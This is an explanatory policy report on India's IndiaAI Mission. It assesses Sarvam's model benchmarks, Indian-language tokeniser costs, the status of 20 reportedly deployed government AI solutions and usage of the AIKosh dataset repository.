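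Sarvam 105B did better on tasks that involve planning and using tools, scoring 25 to GLM-4.5-Air's 21 and INTELLECT-3's 20. Both rivals use slightly more parameters for each token, about 12 billion to Sarvam's 10 billion. But gpt-oss-120B uses only about 5 billion and scored far higher on the overall index. Both new Sarvam models improved on Sarvam M, the company's adaptation of a French model, which had scored 8. Sarvam trained the new models from scratch and overtook its adapted model within a year, although it also used much more computing power for them.

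### Why there is no score for November

Sarvam 105B's score of 18 can't be compared directly with the 65 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November 2026, because the two scores come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests with harder ones in June, and Kimi K2.6, which had scored 54 in April, scored 43 on the new version. Artificial Analysis revised the index again in the autumn. Its *Sarvam* page lists Sarvam 105B's speed and price but has no score for it on the current index.

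Sarvam's models would probably score lower on the new version of the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a quarter of the index is coding and another quarter is knowledge work, mostly long projects in which a model has to search through files and produce finished documents. MiniCPM5, a Chinese model with 2.5 billion active parameters, scored 11, which was then the highest score of any open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion. Nemotron Cascade 2, with about 3 billion, had scored 28 in April, so MiniCPM5's score must come from a much harder scale. Sarvam 30B, with 2.4 billion active parameters, scored only 12 on the easier scale.

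Sarvam has also moved its online service to new weights, labelled 1711, according to its developer guide, *Sarvam-105B*. The label may stand for 17 November. The new weights may be better than the version that Artificial Analysis tested in April, but the guide still quotes the March benchmark scores.

Open-weight models of the same size have improved quickly. In August 2026, Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this Chinese model was one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison can run the Qwen model on a laptop, but it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as Sarvam 30B, so it needs far more calculation for each answer.

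This matters for the sectors that the government most wants to move to Indian models. Business Standard reported in the same article that defence bodies are working on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. These systems cannot use a closed model over the internet. The alternative to Sarvam is an open-weight model such as Qwen or gpt-oss, and on the April scores both Chinese and American developers offered stronger ones of the same size. Officials may still prefer an Indian model because they can question the people who trained it.

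### Tests in Indian languages

The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, so it barely measures ability in Indian languages, which the Mission wanted most. Sarvam built its own test for these languages, starting with 110 questions in English: 50 of general conversation and 20 each on science and technology, mathematics, and coding. It translated them into 22 Indian languages and wrote each translation in both the language's own script and Latin letters, which many Indians use for messages, for a total of 4,840 questions.

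For each question, Gemini 3 compared Sarvam's answer with another model's. It judged fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness, and length. Sarvam supplied English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help it judge usefulness. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of comparisons on average, and 84 per cent in the technical subjects. The 30B model won 89 per cent on average, and 87 per cent in the technical subjects.

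These win rates are high, and including Latin letters makes the test more like real use. Sarvam also published the questions and the judge's instructions, so others can repeat the test with newer rivals. But a win rate does not measure whether the losing answer was good enough. A model that answers correctly in Hindi but uses the wrong script could lose points even though some users would hardly notice.

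The translated questions are a bigger weakness. A question translated from English into Tamil tests whether a model can use Tamil, but it is unlikely to cover a Tamil Nadu land record or a local crop disease. Officials wanted Indian models partly for "representation", which this test barely measures. The test also relies on American models for marking and reference answers. Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 can judge fluency in Santali or Bodo as well as in Hindi, and a panel of native speakers would be much more convincing for the smaller languages.

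Sarvam's claims about language coverage also vary. The test and the tokeniser cover 22 languages, but the developer guide lists only English and the ten most-spoken Indian languages for the 105B model. A customer who needs Maithili or Manipuri should probably not rely on the 90 per cent average.

Artificial Analysis tests Hindi and Bengali separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each. The questions come from a multilingual version of MMLU, an exam-style test that American researchers wrote in English. With 400 questions, a score of 80 has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is enough to hide small differences between good models. Multiple-choice questions also don't test how well a model writes in either language, which is most of what a chatbot or voice assistant has to do.

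### Speech and documents

Indian developers make some of their boldest claims about speech models. According to Odisha Diary, Chariot announced in October 2026 that its live transcription model was more accurate in the ten most-spoken Indian languages than every rival it had tested, including models from Google and the speech company ElevenLabs. Outperforming them would be impressive because some of those rivals processed the whole recording before producing any text, while a live model has to transcribe each word before it receives the rest of the sentence.

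The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It is harder to apply in India than in Britain or America because people mix English words into Hindi, and a transcriber can write "school" in either script. A test that accepts only one spelling will favour models trained on that convention. Chariot chose the rivals and announced the result itself, so its lead needs an outside check.

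Sarvam has made similar claims for two specialised products. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAI, reports that Sarvam Vision, which reads documents, and Bulbul V3, which turns text into speech, beat Gemini and ChatGPT on tests focused on India. This is plausible, because a specialised model can beat a general one at its own job with far less computing. The two products also fit the minister's stated goal of being among the best "in their chosen fields" better than the general language models do. But these results are not evidence that an Indian model has 80 per cent of a frontier model's capacity, since people use frontier models for many things besides reading scanned forms.

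### What a sentence costs in Tamil

Indian models have a more solid advantage in how they cut up text. Companies charge for each token, so a tokeniser that splits Tamil into many small pieces makes Tamil expensive. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for the same 2,009 sentences in English and in the languages of India, 25 combinations of language and script in all. They divided each total by the total for English:

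**parity ratio = tokens in the Indian language ÷ tokens for the same sentences in English**

A ratio of 2 means that the same content costs twice as much as in English on the same model. For Tamil, the ratio was 7.63 with GPT-4's tokeniser, 1.98 with OpenAI's newer one for GPT-4o, and 1.47 with Sarvam's. Sarvam's ratio stayed between 1.21 and 2.50 in every language, which no other developer's tokeniser in the study matched. All three researchers work for Havon AI, a Mumbai company with a rival tokeniser, so they had no obvious reason to favour Sarvam.

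The next table uses their token counts and the list prices of 5 November 2026 to calculate what each company would charge for writing 1,000 average sentences. Sentences are a fairer unit than words because Tamil often expresses in one word what takes several in English.

| Language | GPT-4o: tokens per sentence | Cost of 1,000 | DeepSeek Flash: tokens | Cost of 1,000 | Sarvam 105B: tokens | Cost of 1,000 |
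|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | Rs 25 | 26 | Rs 3.0 | 26 | Rs 1.6 |
| Hindi | 41 | Rs 39 | 74 | Rs 8.3 | 35 | Rs 2.1 |
| Tamil | 52 | Rs 49 | 81 | Rs 9.2 | 39 | Rs 2.3 |
| Odia | 131 | Rs 123 | 147 | Rs 16.7 | 38 | Rs 2.3 |

Generating Tamil text with GPT-4o costs about 21 times as much as with Sarvam 105B, mostly because OpenAI charges almost 16 times as much per token, whatever the language. GPT-4o's tokeniser also needs about a third more tokens for Tamil. DeepSeek charges nearly twice as much per token as Sarvam and uses about twice as many tokens, so the two factors contribute about equally to its higher cost. Sarvam's tokeniser does best in Odia, where it needs less than a third as many tokens as GPT-4o's.

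Efficient tokenisation also lets a model take in longer documents. A model with a limit of 128,000 tokens can take in the Tamil equivalent of 87,000 tokens of English if it uses Sarvam's tokeniser, but only 17,000 if it uses GPT-4's.

This advantage comes partly from training from scratch. Sarvam M kept the tokeniser of the French model it was built on, and needed almost 13 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. Sarvam's new tokeniser cut that to 1.43.

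Foreign companies can close the gap too, and OpenAI has already closed most of it for Hindi and Tamil. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a shortcut in which developers took OpenAI's tokeniser, removed tokens for scripts they did not need and filled 2,372 unused places with common pieces of Indian text.

Chariot claims that its method needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, a figure also reported in Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (2026). That maximum probably comes from a language that OpenAI's tokeniser handles badly, such as Odia or Punjabi, rather than from Hindi. With the GPT-4o tokeniser, Hindi takes 1.57 times as many tokens as English. Dividing by 2.5 would reduce that to 0.63 times, and Hindi is unlikely to need so many fewer tokens than English. If Chariot used the old GPT-4 tokeniser for its comparison, even a 2.5-fold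 reduction would leave Hindi at 1.9 times the English count, which is worse than with the GPT-4o tokeniser.

Much of Sarvam's saving in tokens also disappears when people type in Latin letters. For Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin letters, the ratio is 1.20 with Sarvam's tokeniser and 1.28 with GPT-4o's. Sarvam needs 36 per cent more tokens for Tamil in Latin letters than in Tamil script, while GPT-4o needs only 4 per cent more. If these increases are applied to the earlier ratios, which come from different texts, both tokenisers need about twice as many tokens for Tamil in Latin letters as for English.

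### How much a low price is worth

Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted two Indian models among 257 on sale that August, and its full headline said the cheapest model was also the weakest. That model's price may have fallen since. Arimbur and colleagues used prices of Rs 15 per million input tokens and Rs 60 per million output tokens, while Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists Rs 10 and Rs 25. At Sarvam's listed prices, 1,000 Tamil sentences would cost about Re 1.

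For many buyers, that saving is small compared with the cost of a bad answer. Arimbur and colleagues calculated the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer-service bot handling 100,000 conversations. In Tamil, it was Rs 5,300 with Sarvam 105B and Rs 18,700 with GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. If each failed conversation goes to an employee at a cost of Rs 10, the Rs 13,400 saving is gone once Sarvam's model fails in 1,340 more conversations than OpenAI's, or 1.3 per cent of the total.

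The researchers did not measure answer quality, so their figures do not show which model would be cheaper in practice. The low price matters most for simple, high-volume work that both models do almost equally well, such as sorting messages by topic.

### Models with no outside score

Sarvam's two language models appear to be the only ones from the Mission with a published independent score on a broad test. BharatGen's Param2 and Patram 1.5, Chariot-1, ZenteiQ's two Dhir models, Soket's EKA-1 and Avataar's Varya seem to have none. The 5 to 8 per cent gain that MeitY reported for Chariot-1 measures what one of Chariot's methods adds, not how the finished model compares with Gemini or Qwen.

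The usual tests would not suit some of these models. One part of the Intelligence Index sets 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, an average of 46 pages per task. Param2, which is limited to 4,096 tokens, could not take in that many pages at once. The released version of Param2 is also unfinished, so a low score now might not reflect the final model. Varya needs a different kind of test because it generates video.

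The missing scores matter more if the government asks departments to avoid foreign models. For a tiny fraction of its computing budget, MeitY could pay an outside laboratory to test all the released models. The weights of several are already public, so the laboratory could test those without the developers' permission.

### What a fair test would measure

A useful test would use real questions that farmers, patients and taxpayers have asked public services, in speech and in writing, in the mix of languages and scripts they used. Native speakers would mark the answers without knowing which model produced them, and record whether each answer solved the person's problem. The questions would have to stay private so that developers could not train on them. The test should report results for each language separately, because a good average could hide a model's failure in a language such as Santali.

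The right models to compare an Indian model with depend on the purpose of the test. To test whether it can replace the foreign models people use today, the comparison should include the best closed models available at the time. To test whether it protects India against a foreign government cutting off access, the comparison should be with open-weight models, because India would lose the closed models but keep every open-weight model that someone had downloaded. A Mission model adds to that protection now only where it outperforms those open-weight models or does the same job on cheaper machines. It might add more later if Chinese and American companies stopped publishing their weights, because India would then need people who know how to train a model.

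Such a test would also give the official's figure a meaning. If an Indian model solved 80 problems for every 100 that the best foreign model solved, a ministry could examine the other 20 and decide whether it could accept those failures.

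## The 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions

In August 2026 the government reported 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions, but there seems to be no public list of the 20. Official accounts describe ten of them fairly clearly. Officials reported only one of these ten, a tool for sorting cybercrime complaints, as integrated with the system it serves. The other nine were in pilots or at an early stage of installation.

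### From a ministry's problem to a contract

The application pillar, allocated Rs 689 crore, works mainly through competitions. A ministry or public agency describes a problem, and IndiaAI invites companies and researchers to propose solutions. Judges choose a shortlist, the shortlisted teams develop and test prototypes, and the agency tries the best ones on a small scale. Successful teams can then win a contract or a larger grant.

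The competitions differ in how finished an entry must be. The first competition was open to students and non-profits as well as companies. For the Innovation Challenge 2026, which covers traditional medicine and small businesses, IndiaAI asked for products already on the market and offered a two-year contract worth up to Rs 1 crore. In such cases the Mission gives an existing product a government customer, which is useful but doesn't create a new product.

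A second cancer challenge, which opened in December 2026, brings the 11 competitions that Prasada had counted in the summer to 12.

### From 900 applications to five teams

IndiaAI took applications for its first innovation challenge from 13 August to 30 September 2024 and received 900, according to MeitY's December 2024 reply, *IndiaAI Mission*. In March 2025 it chose 30 teams for the next stage. PIB's *List of team selected for next stage of IndiaAI Innovation challenge* names the teams but doesn't describe their projects. The teams include the engineering institute IIT Delhi, the property website NoBroker and Qure.ai, whose software reads medical scans.

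The next step took more than a year. The government had approved the 30 applications by July 2025, and Construction World still described them as in development after the February 2026 summit. In July 2026 Prasada told the Lok Sabha that IndiaAI had selected five teams for national deployment, one for each of the challenge's five themes. His reply, *IndiaAI Mission*, said that pilots were under way in several states.

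So one application in 30 reached the pilot stage and one in 180 reached the final five. Prasada did not name the five or explain what had happened to the other 25. A pilot is supposed to expose tools that don't work, so dropping 25 would not in itself be a failure. But other departments could learn from the results only if the government published them.

### Sorting cybercrime complaints

People in India report online fraud and other cybercrime on a national portal, which was receiving about 6,000 cases a day in January 2025, according to FinTech BizNews' *IndiaAI Shortlists 20 Teams For CyberGuard Hackathon* (2025). Victims describe what happened in their own words, and a classifier can help sort these descriptions by type of crime. Developers usually train the classifier on complaints that people have already sorted. It then scores each new complaint against every category and picks the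 category with the highest score.

IndiaAI and the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) launched a hackathon for such tools in October 2024 and received 263 responses. According to IndiaAI, they let the best 20 teams refine their models on real complaints and planned pilots for the top three. By July 2026, I4C had integrated one of the tools with its systems to classify complaints and identify new patterns of crime.

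Prasada did not name the developer. The security company CloudSEK reports that it came second, with a tool that checks a complaint as the victim writes it and suggests improvements. CloudSEK's tool mainly helps victims file complaints, so the tool I4C adopted may well be another team's.

There is no published accuracy figure either. At 6,000 complaints a day, a classifier that put 5 per cent in the wrong category would misdirect 300 of them. That could still be an improvement, depending on how many were misdirected before.

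### Faces and documents at the civil service commission

The Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) runs the examinations for India's senior civil service. Because it limits how many times most candidates can take them, some have a reason to apply again under different details. Checking names and birth dates won't catch an applicant who has changed both, so the face authentication challenge asked for software that compares photographs. Such software turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two very similar lists as a likely match.

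The difficulty grows quickly with the number of applicants, because any two of them could be the same person:

**pairs to compare = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2**

The 2026 preliminary examination had 8.19 lakh (819,000) applicants, or about 335 billion possible pairs. Software that wrongly matched one pair in a billion would produce about 335 false matches.

IndiaAI planned to give up to ten finalists a sample of about 5,000 photographs, which form 12.5 million pairs. That is too few pairs to measure such a small error rate. A tool that made no false matches on the sample could easily have an error rate of one in 10 million, which would produce more than 33,000 false matches among the real applicants.

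The organisers also had evidence from HyperVerge, one of the two winners. Biometric Update's *HyperVerge wins IndiaAI face authentication challenge; UIDAI taps six for VC prototypes* reports that the company showed it could match faces across millions of records despite differences in lighting, pose and age. The American standards institute NIST had also tested its software. But Biometric Update gives no error rate for UPSC's applicants.

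Madhyamam's *ഒന്നിലധികം അപേക്ഷകൾ* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UPSC rejected 569 applications, about one in 1,400, after its new AI checks found people who had applied more than once. NDTV's *Upsc News* lists AI-powered removal of duplicates among the measures introduced for that year's examinations.

If UPSC used the winners' software, this figure is the closest thing to a measured outcome for any of the 20 solutions. It probably did, because the task is the same and Prasada said in July that deployment had begun, but neither report names the supplier. The figure also doesn't show how many duplicates the software missed or how many honest applicants it flagged.

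UPSC has another face-checking system that is easy to confuse with this one. On 24 May 2026, invigilators at 2,072 venues used Android phones to compare candidates with their application photographs. About 5.49 lakh candidates sat the examination, and each check took six to eight seconds, according to The Pioneer's *UPSC successfully implements face authentication in Civil Services Prelims 2026* (2026). UPSC developed the phone system itself with help from MeitY's e-governance division, so it is presumably not one of the Mission's 20. Its task is also much simpler, requiring one comparison per candidate instead of hundreds of billions in all.

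Prasada said two more teams, from a separate challenge, are installing software at UPSC that extracts and checks information from documents in several languages. He did not name the teams or give any results.

### Looking for minerals

The Geological Survey of India and IndiaAI asked teams to find promising places to explore for minerals in 39,000 square kilometres of Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh, an area about the size of Kerala. The targets included copper, gold, diamonds and rare earth elements, according to *From cybersecurity to cancer care* (Bose, 2025).

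The usual method is to divide the region into small cells and collect data on each one, such as rock types, magnetism, soil chemistry and satellite images. A model learns which combinations occur near known deposits and scores the other cells by how similar they are. The result is a map of places to investigate, and only fieldwork and drilling can show whether it is right.

Prasada's July reply describes the competition's aim but does not mention a winner, the stage reached or any discovery. A fair test would compare the model's best sites with an equal number chosen by the Survey's own geologists. Exploration takes years, so the lack of a discovery by 2026 is not evidence that the method has failed.

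### Cancer care

IndiaAI and the National Cancer Grid, a hospital network, opened their first cancer challenge in August 2025. They received 299 applications and selected ten solutions for grants of up to Rs 50 lakh (5 million rupees) each. The challenge had seven tracks, including screening, diagnosis, treatment and hospital operations, according to *IndiaAI's Cancer Challenge Selects 10 AI Solutions for Grant Support*.

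In July 2026 the teams were still in ethical review. By 2 December their tools were in clinical validation and pilot use at the network's hospitals, according to Webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions* (2026). No results are available yet.

Validation matters especially for screening, because most people screened are healthy. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer. If it detects 90 per cent of the cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy people, it will find 45 patients and send 995 healthy people for further tests. A hospital needs to know both rates before deciding whether the tool is worth using.

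The second challenge requires technology already validated in a relevant environment. Up to ten teams will receive as much as Rs 50 lakh each, and up to seven of them could later get another Rs 1 crore each to expand. The two funders would pay at most Rs 12 crore in total. Even if all 12 competitions paid out that much, the total would be Rs 144 crore, about a fifth of the pillar's allocation, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be holding the programme back.

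### Which solutions are the 20?

The table shows how far each competition had got, according to Prasada's July reply. The number of cancer solutions comes from Webindia123.

| Competition | Partner | Stage in July 2026 | Solutions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First innovation challenge | Ministries, states and public bodies | Pilots in several states | 5 |
| Cybercrime complaints | I4C | Integrated with I4C's systems | 1 |
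| Face authentication | UPSC | Deployment begun | 2 |
| Document processing | UPSC | Implementation under way | 2 |
| Cancer care | National Cancer Grid | Ethical review | 10 |
| Health insurance claims | National Health Authority | Prototypes and pilots | – |
| Mineral targeting | Geological Survey of India | – | – |
| Financial compliance | National Financial Reporting Authority | – | – |
| Drug regulation | Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation | Prototypes planned | – |
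| Innovation Challenge 2026 | Ministries for traditional medicine and small businesses | First-stage judging | – |
| Transforming governance | Government of Andhra Pradesh | First-stage judging | – |

The numbers in the last column add up to 20. If the government counted this way, half of its deployed solutions were cancer tools awaiting ethical approval eight days before the August reply.

The match may be a coincidence, because the insurance competition had also led to pilots. IndiaAI, the National Health Authority and the Indian Institute of Science ran that competition to speed up decisions on hospital claims and detect fraud, and honoured the winners in May 2026, according to Punjab Kesari's *IndiaAI Mission, NHA felicitate winners of AI hackathon* (2026). The competition's pilots could account for some or all of the other ten.

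The wording of the August reply is consistent with either explanation. ANI's report of it, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, refers to "20 AI solutions being deployed across public sector institutions", which could include unfinished work. EconoTimes later described the same 20 as already in use. According to the July descriptions, one tool was integrated, two had begun deployment, another two were being deployed, and five were in pilots.

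The 62 prototypes are harder to trace. The 30 teams from the first innovation challenge could account for almost half of them, but the government has given no breakdown.

### Do they use the Mission's models?

None of the official accounts names a foundation model, Indian or foreign, behind any of the 20 deployed solutions. This matters little for tools such as face matching and mineral targeting, which normally rely on specialised models and would have little use for a language model such as Sarvam 105B.

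Language models are more relevant to cybercrime complaints, documents and insurance claims. The cybercrime finalists were chosen in January 2025, more than a year before Sarvam released its 30B and 105B models, so their original entries must have used something else. They may have trained a small classifier or adapted a foreign open-weight model, and they could have switched models since. BharatGen and Sarvam both make models that read documents, but there is no public evidence that UPSC uses either.

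The government could settle this by naming the models. Naming them would also help it prepare if it asks critical sectors to prefer Indian ones, as Business Standard reported it might.

### Costs, comparisons and audits

The Ministry of Railways has a system that listens for elephants near the tracks. It covered 141 kilometres of route in February 2026, and the ministry had awarded tenders for another 981, according to EconoTimes. These figures measure the system's current and planned coverage, but not how many elephants it has saved. The Mission has not published comparable figures for its 20 solutions.

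A department would need more than the number of users to judge whether a tool was worth keeping. For the insurance tool, it could compare how long claims took before and after the pilot, count the decisions staff had to reverse, and calculate the software's cost per claim. It would have to record the old figures before the new system took over, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

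Audits matter most where a mistake can harm someone. A false match at UPSC could keep an honest candidate out of the examination, and face recognition can be less accurate for some groups than others. HyperVerge published research in 2023 on how the racial mix of training data affects performance, so the company knows about the problem.

In July, Prasada cited the data protection law among the government's safeguards. The law requires some large data handlers to appoint an auditor. He also cited 13 responsible-AI projects, including tools for measuring fairness and an open-source framework for auditing algorithms. The Mission could try these tools on its own deployments. No independent audit of any of the 20 deployed solutions appears to be public.

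### The 762 problems

After the February 2026 summit, the Cabinet Secretariat asked ministries where AI might help them. It collected 762 problem statements from 62 ministries and departments and passed them to MeitY. *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (ANI, 2026) calls them "use cases" that the Mission had identified, which makes them sound closer to working products than they are. MeitY has given no timetable for choosing projects from the list.

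Dividing the 20 solutions by the 762 problems doesn't give a completion rate, because several of the competitions started before the list existed and the government has not matched their results to the list's entries. The number of prototypes is the same as the number of ministries, 62, by coincidence; there isn't one prototype for each ministry.

The Mission reported 20 solutions two years after its first competition opened. At that rate, about ten a year, it would need 76 years to produce a separate solution for each problem. Many departments could share a good document reader, so they probably need far fewer tools, but competitions alone still look too slow.

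In July 2026 MeitY's e-governance division approved six companies that public bodies can hire directly for AI projects, including the Indian companies TCS and CoRover, Japan's NEC and the American company Kyndryl. The arrangement lasts two years, with a possible third, according to *MeitY Empowers 6 Firms for Government AI Mission* (2026). Direct hiring saves time on procurement but skips the competition that would test several teams on the same problem. A department that hires directly will have to run its own trial to find out whether another tool would have worked better.

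## AIKosh, the government's dataset repository

AIKosh is the Mission's website for sharing datasets and AI models. It had more than 15,000 datasets by August 2026, about twice as many as in February. But the average dataset has had only about four downloads, and some large ones are links to data already public on another site. Neither Sarvam nor BharatGen seems to have reported training a model on data from AIKosh.

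### Who contributes and who can download

MeitY opened AIKosh on 6 March 2025 with 316 datasets, according to The Hindu's *Government launches data platform for Indian AI models* (2025). Most were for building or checking translation tools for Indian languages, and the rest included the 2011 census and satellite images. The site now covers 20 sectors, from farming to law. It also has AI models, examples of how organisations can use AI, and a workspace where users can run code in their browser.

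Government departments supply some of the data. IndiaAI's *Expressions of Interest (EOI) for AIKosh Partners for Dataset Contributions* (2025) also allows Indian universities, companies and non-profits to contribute, but not individuals. The data must be non-personal and at least partly about India. IndiaAI offers contributors recognition, help with cleaning their data and the chance to run hackathons, but the document doesn't mention payment.

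AIKosh's *User Manual* requires an administrator at the contributing organisation and another at AIKosh to approve each dataset. IndiaAI's *What is AIKosh?* promises automated and manual checks before publication. But AIKosh's *Terms of Use* state that the site "does not actively pre-screen Content" and guarantee neither accuracy nor copyright compliance. The administrators may check only that the forms are complete and the files work. A company building a product on a dataset would have to check for itself that the data is correct and that the contributor had the right to share it.

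Contributors choose one of three levels of access. Any registered user can download an open dataset. A restricted dataset appears in searches, but users need the contributor's permission to download it. A private dataset is visible only to its contributor.

Contributors also choose a licence, with options ranging from those that waive all rights to those that forbid commercial use. One option is "NA", which would leave users without clear permission to use the data.

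Hugging Face, one of the sites MeitY looked at when it planned AIKosh, is much more open. A student anywhere can publish a dataset there, and anyone can download many of the files without an account. AIKosh users have to sign in through MeriPehchaan, the Indian government's login service, even to download open data. AIKosh may also give a user's name and email address to the dataset's contributor, so a company might hesitate to download a competitor's dataset.

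These controls are more useful for official records, where users need to know which department supplied the figures, than for a developer who wants to try 20 datasets in an afternoon. In *AI Kosh*, an early review from 2025, Brajeshwar found some interesting datasets but complained that most pages had little information and that datasets were hard to find.

### Four downloads each

The number of datasets has grown much faster than the number of models.

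| Date | Datasets | Models | Registered users | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 316 | over 80 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 5,500 | 251 | 11,000 | 26,000 |
| February 2026 | 7,541 | 273 | – | – |
| June 2026 | 12,056 | 306 | – | – |
| 2 August 2026 | 13,970 | 329 | 26,951 | 55,706 |
| 20 August 2026 | over 15,000 | about 300 | – | – |

The December and February figures come from the Press Information Bureau, which also reported 3.85 lakh (385,000) visits by December. The June figures come from AIKosh's *Bring India's national AI infrastructure to your campus*, which also lists 503 contributing organisations. IndiaAI has since partnered with Karya, a non-profit, to develop language datasets, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI And Karya Sign MoU To Strengthen Inclusive AI Ecosystem*. The 2 August figures come from Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*. The latest count comes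 from a summary of a government release by SuperKalam, an exam-preparation site, titled *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026).

Dividing the 26,000 downloads by February's 7,541 datasets gives about 3.4 downloads per dataset, but the two figures are from different months. With same-date figures, the average was 4.7 in December and 4.0 on 2 August. Downloads more than doubled between those dates, but the number of datasets grew even faster. If the download totals include models, the true averages are slightly lower.

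An average of four downloads could mean that nearly every dataset has a few users, or that 100 popular datasets have 500 downloads each and most of the others have none. New datasets have had little time to attract users, which lowers the average on a site growing this fast. AIKosh already shows the number of downloads on each dataset's page, so the Mission could easily publish how many datasets nobody has downloaded.

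Registered users had downloaded about two items each by August. Sachdeva calls the site's growth impressive but points out that no data shows whether the downloads helped anyone build anything.

### Thousands of hours of speech and 30 old textbooks

The number of datasets is also a poor guide to how much data AIKosh holds. A small table of rainfall figures counts as one dataset, and so does a collection of thousands of hours of speech. There seems to be no public total of words, hours or gigabytes.

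One of the larger datasets is IndicVoices, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat. It has 23,700 hours of speech in 22 languages, recorded from 51,000 people in more than 400 districts, according to AIKosh's *IndicVoices*. Developers can use it to train speech-to-text software. About three quarters of the recordings are unscripted, which makes them closer to how people talk when they call a helpline than recordings of sentences read aloud would be.

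AIKosh gives the file size of IndicVoices as 0 and refers users to Hugging Face for the full description, so it probably doesn't store the recordings itself. It also gives the dataset an "AI readiness" score of 0, while other datasets score 4.5 or 4.8. AIKosh calculates scores from uploaded files, so IndicVoices probably scored 0 because there was no file to check. Anyone who relied on the score would overlook one of the most useful speech collections on the site.

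The IndicVoices speech dataset is older than AIKosh. *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale et al., 2024) described an earlier version with 7,348 hours of speech, of which 1,639 were transcribed, with a median of 73 transcribed hours per language. Coverage was therefore fairly even across languages, which is unusual for Indian-language data and valuable for smaller languages such as Santali and Bodo.

AIKosh lists IndicVoices on two pages, so the official total includes at least one duplicate. AIKosh also gives a file size of 0 for AI4Bharat's Shrutilipi, which contains 6,400 hours of All India Radio news in 12 languages. Shrutilipi's page showed one download in August 2026, compared with 50 on the first IndicVoices page. Neither figure includes downloads made directly from Hugging Face.

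IIT Bombay contributed a dataset made from 30 ancient textbooks on subjects such as astronomy, medicine and mathematics. It contains about 218,000 sentences and 1.5 million words, according to Digital Watch's *IIT Bombay and BharatGen lead AI push with cultural datasets*. Digitising old books can give developers text they could not have collected from the web.

But 1.5 million words is a tiny amount for training a language model. At two tokens per word, that is 3 million tokens, while Sarvam trained its 105B model on four million times as many. Even complete transcripts of IndicVoices would add only about 170 million words, assuming people spoke at 120 words a minute. Datasets of this size are more useful for training speech software, teaching a model about a particular subject or testing how well it handles a language.

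There is no published figure for how much of AIKosh's data was already public. The launch collection included census data that anyone could get elsewhere, and the manual has instructions for adding datasets from "public platforms". Putting public datasets in one place saves developers time but does not give India more data. The search filters listed in the manual include sector, file format, size and licence, but not language, so someone looking for Santali text has to rely on keywords.

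### Did the Mission's models use AIKosh?

Sachdeva writes that Sarvam and BharatGen both trained models on AIKosh data but gives no source. Sarvam and IIT Bombay, which leads BharatGen, also contribute to the site, so a developer could have trained a model on its own data and uploaded that data to AIKosh later. Sachdeva's claim would then be true in a sense, even though AIKosh would have contributed nothing to the model.

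Developers can also collect public text without AIKosh. A year before the site opened, *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) described collecting training text for Indian languages directly from parliamentary debates, state assembly records and eGyanKosh, a national collection of course material. A large developer that already collects text this way has little reason to wait for someone to upload the same documents to AIKosh.

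AIKosh lets contributors link a model to the datasets they used. The Mission could require the developers it subsidises to add these links, which would cost almost nothing. AIKosh doesn't verify the links, but they would at least show which datasets the developers say they used.

### Should the money have gone to data?

The Mission allocated 44 per cent of its budget to compute and 1.9 per cent to datasets, or about Rs 23 for compute for every rupee for data. Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, argued in August 2026 that this is the wrong way round. The argument goes as follows:

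1. Computing gets cheaper without a subsidy. Companies around the world compete to make better chips, and a chip is close to scrap after about eight years.
2. Indian-language data gets scarcer unless someone pays to collect it. Machine-written text is filling the web and crowding out rare words and regional usage. Some languages are losing their last fluent speakers. Privacy laws are also making it more expensive to gather material from people.
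3. The government should therefore spend its next rupee on data, because it can buy computing later for less.

Sahdev would keep the existing compute subsidy. The new money would pay for recording speakers of languages with little written text, and for digitising court records, land records, radio tapes and university theses.

The Mission's own tenders support the claim that computing gets cheaper, with the price of an hour on an H100 SXM falling by a tenth between January and May 2025. But this doesn't make a frontier model cheaper, because the leading developers have responded to better chips by using more of them, as xAI did in Memphis. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model could need nearly ten times as much computing as its 105B model, so it could cost almost five times as much to train even if the price of computing halved.

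Model builders also needed GPUs immediately. Sarvam released its two models 11 months after the government chose it, which would have been impossible if it had waited for cheaper chips. Sahdev argues that subsidising something that would happen anyway mostly makes it happen a few years sooner. Even a few years matter a great deal when models go out of date in months and the government worries that a foreign supplier might cut off access.

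Under the current scheme, private companies own the GPUs and bear the loss as the chips lose value with age, so Sahdev's point about ageing chips doesn't apply. It would apply to the government's plan to buy five years of GPU time, because the government would be fixing a price now for computing that will probably be much cheaper by 2031.

Amitabh Nag, who runs Bhashini, the government's language-technology programme, said in December 2026 that it had started with no data for some languages. It sent people into the field with pictures and recorded speakers describing them, as IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026) reported. Bhashini then asked for voluntary contributions, and states now run paid and unpaid campaigns, including one for Konkani in Goa. Some contributors were unpaid, but collecting the data still took an organised public effort.

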